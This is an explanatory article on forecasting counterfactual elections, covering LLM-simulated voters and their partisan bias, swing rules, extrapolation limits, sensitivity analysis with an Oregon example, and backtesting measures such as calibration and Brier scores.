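Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a forecast of 14 Senate races, fixed five weeks before the vote. The company drew 1,000 imaginary people per state from a table matched to the 2024 results and used GPT-6 Sol to estimate their votes. The forecast's typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. It picked nine winners correctly, compared with ten for the polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in the method doing badly, but it could not change the forecast after seeing the results.

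Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated the House elections. They gave their simulated voters life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read, then used multilevel regression and post-stratification to estimate the vote in each district. The simulation had Democrats winning the national vote by 18.7 points. They won by about 13, so the simulation was about six points too high. The polling average, 8.7 points, was about four too low.

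Both simulations did somewhat worse than the polls, and they missed in opposite directions. Verasight's forecast was 5.7 points too Republican on average, possibly because its table of voters was tied to the 2024 electorate, which had just chosen Trump. An analyst therefore can't fix these simulations by always taking a few points off the Democrats.

### Partisan lean and attempts to correct it

Most of the tests on past elections err in the same direction. Every run by Duan and colleagues overstated Harris's share, by two to six points on average. Overstating her share by three points in every state would have been enough to show her winning all seven swing states.

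Kang found a stronger lean in South Korea. When the prompt contained little more than a voter's demographics, 82% of the simulated moderates voted for the progressive side, and in an earlier setup 97% did. Kang then rewrote the prompt to name the parties each type of voter tends to like, say that moderates had voted for both sides in the past, and ask for the voter's point of view rather than an AI's. The progressive share among moderates fell to 59%, and the average error in a candidate's vote share fell from 36.8 points to 7.1.

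The number of correctly predicted winners stayed at seven out of ten. The plain prompt had produced absurdly large progressive landslides, but most of its predicted winners were correct because progressives did win most of these elections.

This correction creates a problem for counterfactual work. The new prompt presents moderates as about equally likely to vote for either side, so part of the answer now comes from the researcher. That assumption may be reasonable for a normal year, but in a landslide moderates mostly move one way, and the prompt makes the model less likely to predict the shift that the analyst wants to estimate.

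Other corrections have done less:

- **Averaging several models.** In the Korean presidential election of 2025, Lee Jae-myung won 49.4% of the vote. One model gave him 61.3% and another 41.6%, and the average of the two was 51.5%. This works when the leans happen to cancel.
- **Learning weights from past elections.** Kang fitted a correction to four elections at a time and tried it on the fifth. The average error fell only from 6.1 points to 5.8, and the number of correct winners fell from four to three. On the local elections of 2022 it cut the error from 2.3 points to 1.6 but still picked the wrong party. When Kang refitted the correction to shuffled election results, it did nearly as well on the one election tested, so it had probably not learned much.
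- **Asking again, or asking for fairness.** Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, simulated real survey respondents from three American elections. Neither repeated questions nor an instruction to be fair reduced the errors for particular groups, and a fairness instruction could double them.
- **A better model and more data.** In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and extra facts about each voter did not reliably help.

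Qi and colleagues found that leaving some facts out of the profiles can help. Removing education cut the largest error for an education group by 64% in one of their two models. But removing race raised the average error for racial groups by over 40%, so there is no general rule about how much to include.

Their results also show that accurate predictions of individual votes don't guarantee accurate vote shares. The models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, but the vote share of some groups was off by 10 points or more. Suppose 60 of 100 people in a group vote Democratic, and the simulation gets 15 of the 100 wrong. If it turns eight Republicans into Democrats and seven Democrats into Republicans, the Democratic share is off by one point. If it turns 15 Republicans into Democrats, the share is off by 15 points. Asking the model about each person five times doesn't help if it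 makes the same mistake every time.

*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that models predict polls more accurately when asked how a whole group would divide than when asked how a single imaginary person would answer, so asking about groups may be the better approach.

### Voters who are too much alike

To count seats correctly, a simulator also has to get the differences between places right, and Kang's simulations made them much too small. In the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024, they underestimated the Democratic Party by about 30 points in South Jeolla, one of its strongholds, and the conservatives by more than 25 points in Daegu, their stronghold. They also underestimated the gap between young men and young women. In 2022, exit polls found that support for the conservative candidate differed by 24.9 points between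 men and women in their twenties, but the difference was only 6 to 7 points in the two best simulations.

Verasight's Senate forecast got the direction of most divides between groups right but also understated their size. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found earlier that simulated groups drift toward an even split. The simulated estimates missed by 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, but by only 6.6 for the whole sample, partly because errors in opposite directions cancel.

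These errors may barely affect a national vote share, but they can badly distort a seat count. If every simulated district is too close to the national average, too many of them will change hands when the national vote shifts, and the seats-votes curve will be too steep.

Kang ran one seat-by-seat test, on 244 districts in the 2024 parliamentary election, with the names of the real candidates in the prompts.

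| | Simulated seats | Real seats |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic Party | 124 | 155 |
| People Power Party (conservative) | 118 | 86 |

The simulation correctly predicted the largest party, unlike an earlier version without candidates' names. It predicted the correct winner in 165 districts, or 67.6%. Predicting a Democratic win in every district would have been right in 155, or 63.5%.

### New candidates and new rules

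Researchers hope language models can show what happens when the ballot changes, but the Korean results so far aren't encouraging. The centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4% of the vote in 2017, compared with 0.9% in the main simulation. Kang first suspected that text written after the election had made Ahn look like a minor figure. But Ahn's simulated share rose to 18.8% when Kang listed him first, described his promises as fully as those of the two leading candidates, and presented the race as a three-way contest.

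The program could produce a realistic vote for Ahn, but only after a researcher had decided how prominent to make him. Pre-election polls could guide that decision in 2017. There are no polls for a candidate who never ran, and how the researcher presents that candidate might affect the result more than anything else in the simulation.

In 2025 the error went the other way. The third candidate, Lee Jun-seok, won 8.3%, but the three models tested with him on the ballot gave him 14%, 25% and 32%. In the model that gave him 32%, adding him turned a simulated 27-point victory for Lee Jae-myung into a narrow defeat.

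In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) changed the electoral rule instead. Political scientists expect voters to abandon candidates who can't win, which should leave at most one more serious candidate than there are seats in the district, so two for one seat and three for two seats. The researchers gave 100 simulated voters seven parties to choose from, took a vote, announced the result as a poll, and had everyone vote again. They repeated this ten times for each model.

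The outcome measure is the effective number of candidates, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Two candidates with 50% each give 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If three candidates win 60%, 30% and 10%, the number is about 2.2, because the third adds little. The table shows this number for the second vote.

| Seats in the district | Expected maximum | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 4 12B |
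|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.45 | 1.48 | 2.27 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.99 | 2.49 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 2.89 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 3.30 | 2.68 |
| 5, shared proportionally | none | 2.56 | 2.44 | 2.20 | 2.15 |

With one seat, the votes gathered around roughly two candidates, as the theory predicts. But the theory only sets a maximum, so most of the other numbers satisfy it too. The main problem is in the last row, where the simulated voters gathered around the leaders almost as much as they did with one seat, even though proportional rules give voters little reason to abandon a small party. They seem to have followed the poll more than they responded to the rule.

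The prompts make this harder to judge. They included a discussion of wasted votes, permission to vote strategically and the names of the likely winners, except under the proportional rule. A simulated voter that switches after reading this may only be following the prompt's suggestion. Onami and colleagues would have to run the poll without that text to find out whether the voters would switch anyway.

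They also simulated real elections in seven countries, replacing party names with anonymous labels, which gives some protection against leakage. Although they told the simulated voters how the parties had done in the previous election, their best model identified the party with the most seats in only two countries, Germany and Japan.

### Changing one fact in a prompt

An analyst who wants to know how a voter would behave in a redrawn district might change one line of the voter's profile from "lives in a competitive district" to "lives in a safe Republican district". Redrawing the lines doesn't change the voter's home, job or religion. But people in safe Republican districts tend to be more rural and more conservative, and the model's training text reflects this. The model may therefore answer as if the voter were a different person, and the analyst would mistake the change in its answer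 for an effect of the map.

Confounding occurs when something else changes along with the thing under study. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated it by having GPT-4o mini answer as a customer while they varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal level. When they raised a product's price, the model also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, although neither should depend on what the experimenter charges today.

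Then they compared simulated purchases with the answers of about 1,000 real people. As the price rose, the real people bought less, but the simulated customers bought more at first and then less. A shop that relied on the simulation might therefore raise a price and expect to sell more.

Adding demographic details to the simulated customers helped but did not solve the problem. Adding more facts creates a new problem, because a model gives the competitor's price more weight when the prompt mentions it than a real shopper in a hurry would. Gui and Toubia had more success describing the experiment itself in the prompt, so that the model would not treat the price as a clue about anything else. This improved the results in every model they tested.

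An election analyst could do the same by telling the model that a court has moved the boundary and that nobody has changed address. This seems worth trying, but Gui and Toubia tested the approach on groceries, and voting may be harder to simulate.

A more basic difficulty is that results depend on how the prompt is worded. *FlockVote* tested eight neutral versions of the same prompt for Pennsylvania, and Harris's support ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%. One simulated woman over 75 switched from Harris to Trump when the two names swapped places in the answer form, because the program gave 50% to whichever came second. If wording alone can move the result by 22 points, a two-point difference between a real and a counterfactual scenario can't be trusted unless it holds across many wordings.

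Language models do better in comparisons with real experiments, two of which Gui and Toubia summarize. Across 70 American studies, the effects that GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern, but it consistently overestimated their size. Across 11 experiments in behavioral economics, simulations reproduced only about half of the effects. Language models may therefore be fairly good at ranking changes by how much they matter, but worse at estimating how many points each is worth, which the analyst needs to know for a close election.

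### What would count as a success

*PoSSUM* (2025), which builds simulated samples from real social media users, sets the sensible standard that a simulated sample should reflect real changes in opinion over time, not changes caused by how the researcher built it. For elections, this means scoring how well the simulation predicts the change in vote shares from one election to the next, using the same prompt and a model that wasn't trained on either result. Matching the vote shares in a single election is much easier, because past results and party loyalty largely determine them.

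Counterfactual questions need a further test, which survey experiments could provide. A researcher could show a random half of real respondents the actual ballot and the other half a ballot with an extra candidate, and run both ballots through the simulator before seeing the answers. If the simulated difference between the ballots matched the real one across many candidates and wordings, researchers would have good reason to trust the simulator on a candidate nobody had polled.

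Real changes in election rules offer a second way to test simulated voters. A model whose training text ended before Germany voted in February 2025 could simulate that election under both the old and the new electoral law. The real result, including the higher share for the Christian Social Union, would test the simulation under the new law.

Until the method passes tests like these, its main advantage is its low cost. An analyst could run hundreds of scenarios overnight, find the few where the simulated vote changes most, and spend the polling budget asking real people about those.

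## Checking the assumptions behind the answer

A swing rule, a fitted model and a language model can each produce a full set of district results for an election that never happened, and the seats will always add up. For the total to be a credible answer, four things have to be true:

1. The change is specific enough to have one answer.
2. The differences between districts would have stayed much the same.
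3. Candidates, parties and voters would not have reacted in ways that the simulation leaves out.
4. The imagined election is close enough to past elections for them to be a guide.

A simulator that reproduces past elections gives some support to the assumption about districts and very little to the rest.

### One vote share, many elections

"Republicans win half the vote in Oregon" leaves open how much their share changes in each district. Raising their average share across the five districts from 43.72% to 50% takes 31.4 points in total, which could be divided among the districts in many ways. Uniform swing adds 6.28 points to each district and gives Republicans two seats. Here are two other ways to reach the same average.

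| Republican share in 2016 | Three middle districts gain 10.47 points each | Weakest and strongest districts gain 15.7 points each |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1% | 22.1% | 37.8% |
| 38.3% | 48.77% | 38.3% |
| 41.7% | 52.17% | 41.7% |
| 44.6% | 55.07% | 44.6% |
| 71.9% | 71.9% | 87.6% |
| Republican seats | 3 | 1 |

Republicans could win any number of seats from one to four. They can't average 50% if they are below half in all five districts, or above half in all five. Winning four seats would take only 25.4 of the 31.4 points, if those points fell in exactly the right places. The vote share alone therefore rules out only a clean sweep by either party, and the rest of the answer depends on an assumption about where the extra votes appear. *Implementing partisan symmetry* makes this objection to seats-votes curves in general, because there are "many ways, not one way" for votes to shift by a given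 amount.

Naming a cause for the gain solves this problem. If voters all over the country turn against a Democratic president, the gain might be fairly even across seats. If Republicans find better candidates and more money for the seats they could win, most of the gain would come in the middle three. It is harder to think of a cause that would move only the safest seats, so the one-seat version is less plausible than the others, though it is still consistent with "half the vote".

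A simple test is to look for two different events that both fit the wording of the question. If they give different seat totals, the analyst has to pick one or report both. The analyst can also work out how uneven the gain must be before the total changes. In Oregon, a uniform gain gives Republicans two seats. If part of the gain goes only to the three middle districts and the rest is spread evenly, they get a third seat once that part reaches about 48% of the gain. If part of it instead goes only to the weakest and strongest districts, they drop to one seat once that part passes 14%. The two-seat answer is therefore much more sensitive to the second kind of unevenness.

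### Districts that keep their places

Uniform swing and related methods assume that districts keep roughly the same positions relative to one another when the overall vote moves. Katz and colleagues formalize a version of this as the "Stable Electoral System" assumption, under which the way district votes vary does not depend on which result happened to occur. In their example of how this can fail, a party with 60% of the vote would win 70% of the seats if we start from one election and 80% if we start from another, so no single seats-votes curve exists to give the answer.

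This can happen even when a test on past elections shows no problem. Suppose half of a state's districts are rural and half are suburban, and party A gains support in the rural districts and loses it in the suburban ones.

| | A's share, rural | A's share, suburban | Average | A's seats | A's seats with three more points everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First election | 55% | 48% | 51.5% | Half | All |
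| Second election | 60% | 43% | 51.5% | Half | Half |

A's average vote share didn't change, so uniform swing predicts that the second election will repeat the first, and A does win half the seats again. The seat prediction is correct even though the predicted vote share is off by five points in every district. But if we use uniform swing to estimate how many seats A would have won with 54.5% of the vote, we get all of them with one election as the baseline and half of them with the other.

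An analyst can check for this problem by subtracting the overall swing from each district's own swing. If the remaining differences look random, the simulator's random variation between districts can account for them. If they vary with a factor such as education, ethnicity or how rural the district is, the parties' coalitions are changing. The analyst can then estimate a separate swing for each kind of area and report the seat total with each of the last two elections as the baseline.

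Katz and colleagues argue that relative positions are usually very stable and that the overall swing is volatile, and the 646 state elections they studied support this. But each of their tests covered one step, from one election to the next on the same map. A simulation with a baseline from eight or ten years ago spans several steps, and small shifts in the same direction add up.

### Candidates and parties who see it coming

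The people involved in an election adjust to what they expect, so changing one thing in a spreadsheet and holding the rest fixed may not show what would have happened. In Utah in 2016, a Republican vote in the 3rd congressional district went to Jason Chaffetz, a hard-right member of the House. In the neighboring 4th, it went to Mia Love, a Black Republican who spoke out about racial inequality. *Implementing partisan symmetry* uses this case to explain why it isn't clear that a Love voter would still vote Republican if the line moved and put them in Chaffetz's district.

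There is evidence that voters are steadier than this suggests. Hicks and McKee found that voters in Pennsylvania's redrawn districts did not change their preferences, and that a new incumbent had little or no effect on their choices. This supports recounting old votes on a new map, though the evidence comes from one state.

Parties and candidates seem to react more. Stephanopoulos and Warshaw (2020), in *The Impact of Partisan Gerrymandering on Political Parties*, compared parties that a map favored with those it hurt, in Congress and in state legislatures. Candidates were less likely to run where the map was against their party. Two posts on Election Law Blog give the size of the link. For each standard deviation of extra tilt in a map, the party it hurts runs candidates in fewer state house seats, a drop of three percentage points compared with the other party. The hurt party's share of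 campaign contributions also falls by about five points, and the relative quality of its candidates by about nine.

These are associations, and a party may be short of money and candidates for the same reasons that it lost control of the map. But if even part of the link is causal, votes cast under a gerrymander already reflect the weaker candidates and smaller budgets of the party it hurt. Simply recounting those votes on a neutral map would then understate how well that party would have done there.

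Members of Congress also leave when they expect to lose, which makes it harder to simulate a better or worse year for their party. Brookings' *House retirement wave signals deep institutional frustration* (2026) counted 56 House members who were not seeking re-election by mid-April, the most in over 30 years. They included 35 Republicans, about 16% of the party's House members. A running tally from Michigan Public (2025) had reached 58 about six months before the vote, more than in any election cycle since 1930 except 1992. An Associated Press analysis published by PBS found that a few members left rather than run in unfamiliar, redrawn districts.

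If the national mood had favored Republicans, some of those 35 would presumably have stayed. Nobody knows how many, because 60% of the retiring Republicans were running for other offices and several members complained about the atmosphere in Congress. We can still put an upper limit on the effect. If a sitting member adds about two points to the party's vote share, as Ebanks and colleagues estimate for recent elections, then keeping all 35 would have saved only those of the 35 seats that Republicans lost with at least 48% of the vote.

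A common way to measure the incumbency advantage is to compare parties that barely won a seat with parties that barely lost one. Hainmueller, Hall and Snyder (2014), in *Assessing the External Validity of Election RD Estimates*, point out that this measures the advantage only where the parties are tied. An analyst who uses this estimate for a retirement in a safe seat is assuming that the advantage is the same there.

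### Voters who know the likely result

Whether people vote depends partly on how close they expect the result to be. In *Do Polls Affect Elections?*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) used daily counts of mail-in votes in Geneva during Swiss referendums and found that turnout rose sharply right after the release of a poll showing a closer race.

Two French cases show the effect of knowing more than a pre-election poll can reveal. Voters in some of France's overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had made the mainland's result public, until a reform changed the timing. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used this change to estimate that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made people more likely to vote for the winner. In the 2017 presidential runoff, Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls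 before French polling stations had closed, and *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* found that turnout then fell by 3 to 4 points. The smaller drop would make sense if many people had already voted.

*Opinion Polls, Turnout and the Demand for Safe Seats* (2024), by Eleonora Alabrese and Thiemo Fetzer, finds that in Britain, national polls that predict a one-sided election reduce turnout, especially in constituencies that people think are safe. A simulation that uses uniform swing to turn a landslide into a close election includes only the people who voted in the landslide, but a close race would have drawn out other voters, more of them in some places than in others.

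A large change in turnout doesn't have to change who wins. Suppose party A has 51% of the vote in a district with 70% turnout, and turnout drops by 11 points because everyone knows the national result. A keeps the seat unless more than about 56% of the voters who drop out are its supporters. An analyst therefore needs to know whose supporters respond more. The studies show that turnout responds, but they provide less complete evidence on this question.

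### Holding a consequence fixed

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) describes "post-treatment bias", which arises when an analyst holds fixed something that the change would itself have altered. In its example, a researcher measuring how much party loyalty affects the vote controls for how people intended to vote five minutes before they entered the booth. The effect of party loyalty then almost disappears, because loyalty affects the vote mostly by shaping that intention. A recount of the 2026 House votes on the old maps has the same fault, because it keeps the retirements and television spending that the new maps caused.

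Running the simulation with and without the consequences doesn't reliably give upper and lower limits on the true effect. King and Zeng cite work by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum showing that the true effect can be larger or smaller than both estimates. They suggest changing the question instead, so that things that move together in the real world move together in the simulation. An analyst could ask what would have happened with the 2024 maps *and* the pattern of candidates and spending that usually goes with maps like those. The estimate by Coriale and colleagues, which compares real elections under different mapmakers, already works this way.

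The date of the change helps show how much people's responses to it matter. A map adopted a year before the election gives members time to retire, challengers time to pick a district and donors time to move their money. A storm on polling day affects turnout, but it comes too late for candidates to withdraw. For each group, the analyst can ask whether its members knew about the change before they had to decide, and which way they would have moved. Without a good estimate of the response, the analyst can still report how large it would have to be to change the seat total.

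### How far is too far?

King and Zeng mainly discuss distance from the data, the problem their line and curve illustrate. A political scientist who fits a line to American data on inflation and presidential approval can use it to predict how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 points or by 200. The margin of error grows with distance from the data, but calculating it requires assuming that the line is the right shape, and no one has seen what happens at 200 points.

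They prove that this is a general problem. Take two models, g<sub>1</sub> and g<sub>2</sub>, that give about the same answer at the center of the data, X\*. Suppose that neither curve is ever steeper than some limit, L<sub>1</sub> for one and L<sub>2</sub> for the other. Then at any other point x,

|g<sub>1</sub>(x) − g<sub>2</sub>(x)| ≤ (L<sub>1</sub> + L<sub>2</sub>) × |x − X\*|

A model's prediction can differ from its value at the center by at most the model's steepest slope times the distance from the center. If two models agree at the center and their predictions then move in opposite directions, the gap between them is the sum of the two changes. So the largest possible disagreement grows with distance, whatever the models are.

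Uniform and proportional swing give similar results when a party's support changes little, but can differ widely when it changes a lot. In the earlier example, a party fell from 45% to 21% overall. In a district where it started with 65%, the two rules' predictions differ by 10.7 points after that 24-point loss, but would differ by only 0.9 points after a two-point loss. Past elections with small swings therefore provide little evidence about which rule to use when a party's support collapses.

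But the formula gives only a ceiling on disagreement between models, and the actual disagreement may be far lower. In this example the slopes are 1 and 1.44, so the ceiling after a 24-point loss is about 59 points, more than five times the real gap. Disagreement between models is also not the same as error. Katz and colleagues, including King, found that uniform swing did no worse on large swings than on small ones, so a simulation can move some way from its baseline and still be accurate.

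King and Zeng offer two checks that don't require the analyst to try out every possible model.

With one variable, the **convex hull** of the past data is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the past points on a graph. The analyst fills in between known cases when a counterfactual falls inside the hull, and extrapolates when it falls outside. Here are five invented elections.

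| Party's vote share | Share of its members running again |
|---|---|
| 44% | 80% |
| 46% | 86% |
| 49% | 85% |
| 52% | 91% |
| 55% | 93% |

Suppose we simulate an election in which the party wins 54% of the vote while only 80% of its members run again. Each number is within its past range, so checking them one at a time will reveal no problem. But the party has never combined a high vote with so many retirements, and the point lies well outside the band.

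The distance from the imagined election to a past one is the gap on each variable divided by that variable's range, averaged across the variables. The nearest of the five past elections, in the third row, is at a distance of (5/11 + 5/13) / 2 ≈ 0.42, or 42% of the way across the data. King and Zeng suggest calculating the share of past cases that lie within a typical distance, which was about 0.1 in the data they examined.

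Those data covered democracy and its effects, a heavily studied subject. Switching every full autocracy to full democracy, and the reverse, produced 5,814 counterfactual cases, and only 28% of them fell inside the hull. Asking what would have happened if Poland had turned autocratic in 1990 fell inside because the data included autocracies similar to Poland, while the same question about Canada in 1996 fell outside.

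Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected that these checks are too strict because, with many variables and few cases, most points fall outside the hull even when they all come from the same population. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that the data really are that sparse. Dividing each of ten variables into ten groups gives ten billion combinations, and a thousand observations leave nearly all of them empty. King and Zeng say a researcher can relax the test by assuming what the wider population looks like, but the answer then depends on that assumption instead of the data. To illustrate extrapolating far beyond the data, they cite Mark Twain's calculation that the Mississippi, which was getting 1.3 miles shorter each year, must have been 1.3 million miles long a million years earlier.

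With about five elections per American map and five variables, the convex hull of the data is so flat that almost every counterfactual falls outside it, and failing the test tells you little. The test is more useful when applied to a few variables that clearly matter, or to individual districts, since thousands of past contests are available. Passing doesn't prove much either, because the test covers only the variables you include. For example, an election with a new party could look ordinary on vote share and retirements. Election Updates, a blog at Caltech, argued that the warning matters especially for research on election reform, where researchers have to predict the effects of changing an existing practice.

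Rougher limits also apply to how lopsided a state can be. *Implementing partisan symmetry* quotes Bernard Grofman and King, who meant their simulations of swapped vote shares only for potentially competitive places and suggested 40% to 60% of the vote for each party as a guide. Only about half of the states had a recent Senate vote in that range. In Utah, which is far outside it, the uniform swing needed to reverse the parties' positions would reduce the Republican vote to zero in 199 of 2,123 precincts. Katz and colleagues concede that in states like this, asking what would happen if the parties swapped vote shares may still make sense, but trying to answer "may be fruitless".

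### A sensitivity analysis to repeat at home

A reader with a spreadsheet can test most seat estimates in an afternoon:

1. Reproduce the published answer with the simplest rule.
2. Keep the overall vote the same and try other swing rules.
3. Go back to the first rule and try other causes, by moving the gain to different kinds of districts.
4. Add the reactions that seem most likely, using measured sizes where they exist, and adjust the other districts so that the overall vote stays the same.
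5. Combine changes that made no difference alone.
6. Report the lowest and highest totals, and the smallest change that moves the answer.

This is what happens in Oregon with the Republican average fixed at 50%.

| What varies | Setting | Republican seats |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Uniform swing | 2 |
| Rule | Multiply every Republican share by 1.144 | 2 |
| Rule | Multiply every Democratic share by 0.888 | 2 |
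| Rule | Logistic | 2 |
| Cause | Gain only in the three middle districts | 3 |
| Cause | Gain only in the weakest and strongest districts | 1 |
| Reaction | Democrats move money to the closest district and save two points there | 1 |
| Reaction | The Democrat in the 41.7% district retires, worth two points to Republicans | 2 |

All four rules agree, so an analyst who varied only the rule would have reported two seats with great confidence. The cause matters much more than the rule. The reactions nearly change the total in both directions. Under uniform swing, Republicans win their second seat with 50.88%, so Democrats need to save only 0.9 points there to keep it. The retirement raises the Republican share to 49.98% in the 41.7% district, and a slightly higher estimate of the incumbency advantage would give them a third seat.

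Step 5 matters because small changes add up. Giving 30% of the gain only to the middle districts would not win Republicans a third seat, and neither would a retirement worth one point in the 41.7% district, but the two together would.

The analyst should also add random variation. If each district varies around its uniform-swing result with a standard deviation of four points, Republicans win one seat in about 26% of runs, two in 51%, three in 21% and four in 2%. The statewide average also drifts a little in these runs; a stricter version would hold it fixed. These percentages reflect chance under one set of assumptions, while the table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. Averaging the table's rows would treat them as equally likely, which nobody has shown.

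An analyst could publish the result in two sentences: "Republicans would probably have won two of Oregon's five seats with half the vote, but they could quite possibly have won one or three. The swing rule makes no difference, but a change of 0.9 points in one district would lose them the second seat."

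## Testing a simulator against real elections

A hypothetical election, such as one in which Republicans won half the votes in Oregon, has no real result to check a simulation against. But an analyst can run the same simulator on elections with known results and compare its output with what happened. Some of these tests are much more relevant to a counterfactual than others, and most require more elections than have been held.

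### Six tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test is whether a simulator reproduces the election its builder fitted it to. Passing shows only that the simulator is flexible enough to produce one realistic result, and a builder who adds enough settings can always pass. A failure is still useful, as when Mitra's polarization model couldn't match Tripura's result with any setting.

An out-of-sample test is harder because the simulator has to predict results that played no part in building it. FiftyPlusOne, a polling website that forecasts congressional elections, ran this kind of test on every federal election from 2012 to 2024. For example, to see how its model would have forecast the 2018 midterms in July 2018, it gave the model only the polls, expert race ratings and reported donations to candidates available at that time, along with the results of earlier elections.

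Even when a test withholds later results from a model, the people who build it can still be influenced by them. FiftyPlusOne's model gives polls more weight when they clash sharply with other evidence about a heavily polled race, and the site notes that this rule helped the model predict Democratic Senate wins in 2012, one of the elections in the test. Anyone designing a model today knows how 2012 turned out and may prefer features that would have worked then, though the effect is probably small.

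Out-of-sample tests also measure two abilities together, predicting the national vote and converting it into seats. Race to the WH's *How the House Forecast Works* reports that the site's 2024 forecast did very well on individual races but overrated the Democrats' chance of a majority. To estimate how many seats a party would have won with half the vote, the analyst sets the vote share, so only the ability to convert votes into seats matters.

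A conditional backtest measures that ability separately. The analyst gives the simulator the true overall vote from a past election that its builder did not use to fit it, then checks the district results it produces. Suppose a simulator predicts 52% of the vote and 230 of 400 seats for a party that goes on to win 49% and 195 seats. If it produces 198 seats when the analyst enters the true 49%, then the wrong national vote caused 32 of the 35 seats of error, and the simulator may still be good for counterfactuals. Another simulator might predict 52% and 195 seats, which matches the actual seat total, but produce only 165 seats, 30 too few, when the analyst enters 49%.

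If the forecaster has published thousands of simulated elections, nobody needs to run the program again. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* arranges 40,000 simulations by the Democrats' margin in the national House vote. An analyst with the data could keep only the simulations near the real margin.

Most elections resemble the one before, so a conditional backtest covers mainly small swings, while many counterfactual questions are about large ones. If a simulator misses by an average of 4 seats in 17 elections with small swings and by 25 seats in three with large swings, its overall average miss is about 7 seats, which understates the likely error in a simulated landslide. Scoring the large swings separately avoids this problem, but there are few of them. Morris (2026), in *Trump wasn't on the ballot, but Trumpism was*, projects a 15.5-point swing in the margin against the president's party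 in 2026. Of the 21 midterms since 1946, only 2010 had a larger swing, at 17.8 points.

Unlike these tests, a natural experiment involves the change the analyst wants to simulate. For example, Australia's states adopted compulsory voting at different times. The analyst gives the simulator only data from before the change, simulates the change, and compares the result with what happened. Other things will have changed too, so the analyst also needs data from places that kept the old rule. Even a simulator that predicts Australia's results correctly could be wrong about a country where the poor already vote.

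New district maps provide more natural experiments. But the big test of LogisTiCC left out the first election on each new map, which would show how well a simulator handles new district lines. The same team's 2026 forecast does cover the nine states that had just redrawn their districts, so comparing its errors there with its errors elsewhere would partly test this.

The strongest evidence comes from a prediction published before the vote, because nobody can adjust a model to fit a result that doesn't exist yet. Ebanks, Katz and King (2026), in *ElectIt*, posted forecasts for every House and Senate race along with their data and methods, because "academics learn by making themselves vulnerable to being proven wrong". For counterfactual work, it is most useful to publish a list of conditional predictions, such as the number of seats the Democrats would win with 52%, 54% or 56% of the vote.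 After the election, researchers can check only the entry closest to the real vote, because the others are still counterfactuals.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest measure is the error in seats, which is the simulated total minus the real one. Wrong calls in different districts can cancel out in the total, so analysts also measure the error in each district's vote share, often as a root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error). Squaring makes one miss of ten points count as much as 25 misses of two points.

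Coverage is the share of real outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and it should be close to the stated level. An analyst can always get 100% coverage by making the intervals wide enough.

Analysts check a simulator's probabilities with a calibration plot. They group all the forecasts of around 10%, around 20% and so on, and plot each group's forecast chance against how often the event happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. In FiftyPlusOne's backtest, candidates with a 75% chance won about 82% of the time, so the model was slightly underconfident. The plot pools forecasts from 200 days before each election until election day, so the same race can appear many times, and there are far fewer independent results than forecasts.

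The Brier score combines calibration with how much the forecasts help to predict each race. For one event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. It is a "proper" score, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes that a party has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for stating 70%, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, suggests that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score zero, but that also requires certainty. In this example nobody can do better than 0.21 on average.

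Scores mean little without a baseline. FiftyPlusOne's House forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.029 in its backtests, where 0 is perfect. A forecaster who correctly gave the favorite a 99% chance in 400 seats, but knew nothing about the other 35 and gave each party 50%, would score about the same. The site also picked 96.2% of House winners correctly. In 2024, all but 16 of the 435 districts elected a House member from the party that carried the district for president, so someone who knew the presidential results could have picked 96.3% of the winners.

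A seat total is a number rather than a yes-or-no event, so ElectIt's measures include the continuous ranked probability score. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the simulated totals and y is the real total, the score is the average of |X − y| minus half the average of |X − X′|. The first term penalizes distance from the real total, and the second gives some credit for uncertainty, measured by the spread of the simulated totals. The scores below are for two simulators that both center on 239 seats, and lower is again better.

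| Standard deviation of simulated seats | Score if the party wins 241 | Score if it wins 260 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seats | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| 12 seats | 2.9 | 14.6 |

The confident simulator does better when the result is close to its estimate and worse when it isn't.

### How little a few elections prove

If a model's 95% intervals contain the result only 80% of the time, they will still contain all five results in a test on five elections 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and all ten in a test on ten elections 11% of the time.

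| Elections | Chance of a perfect record, true coverage 80% | Chance of a perfect record, true coverage 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 14 | 4% | 49% |
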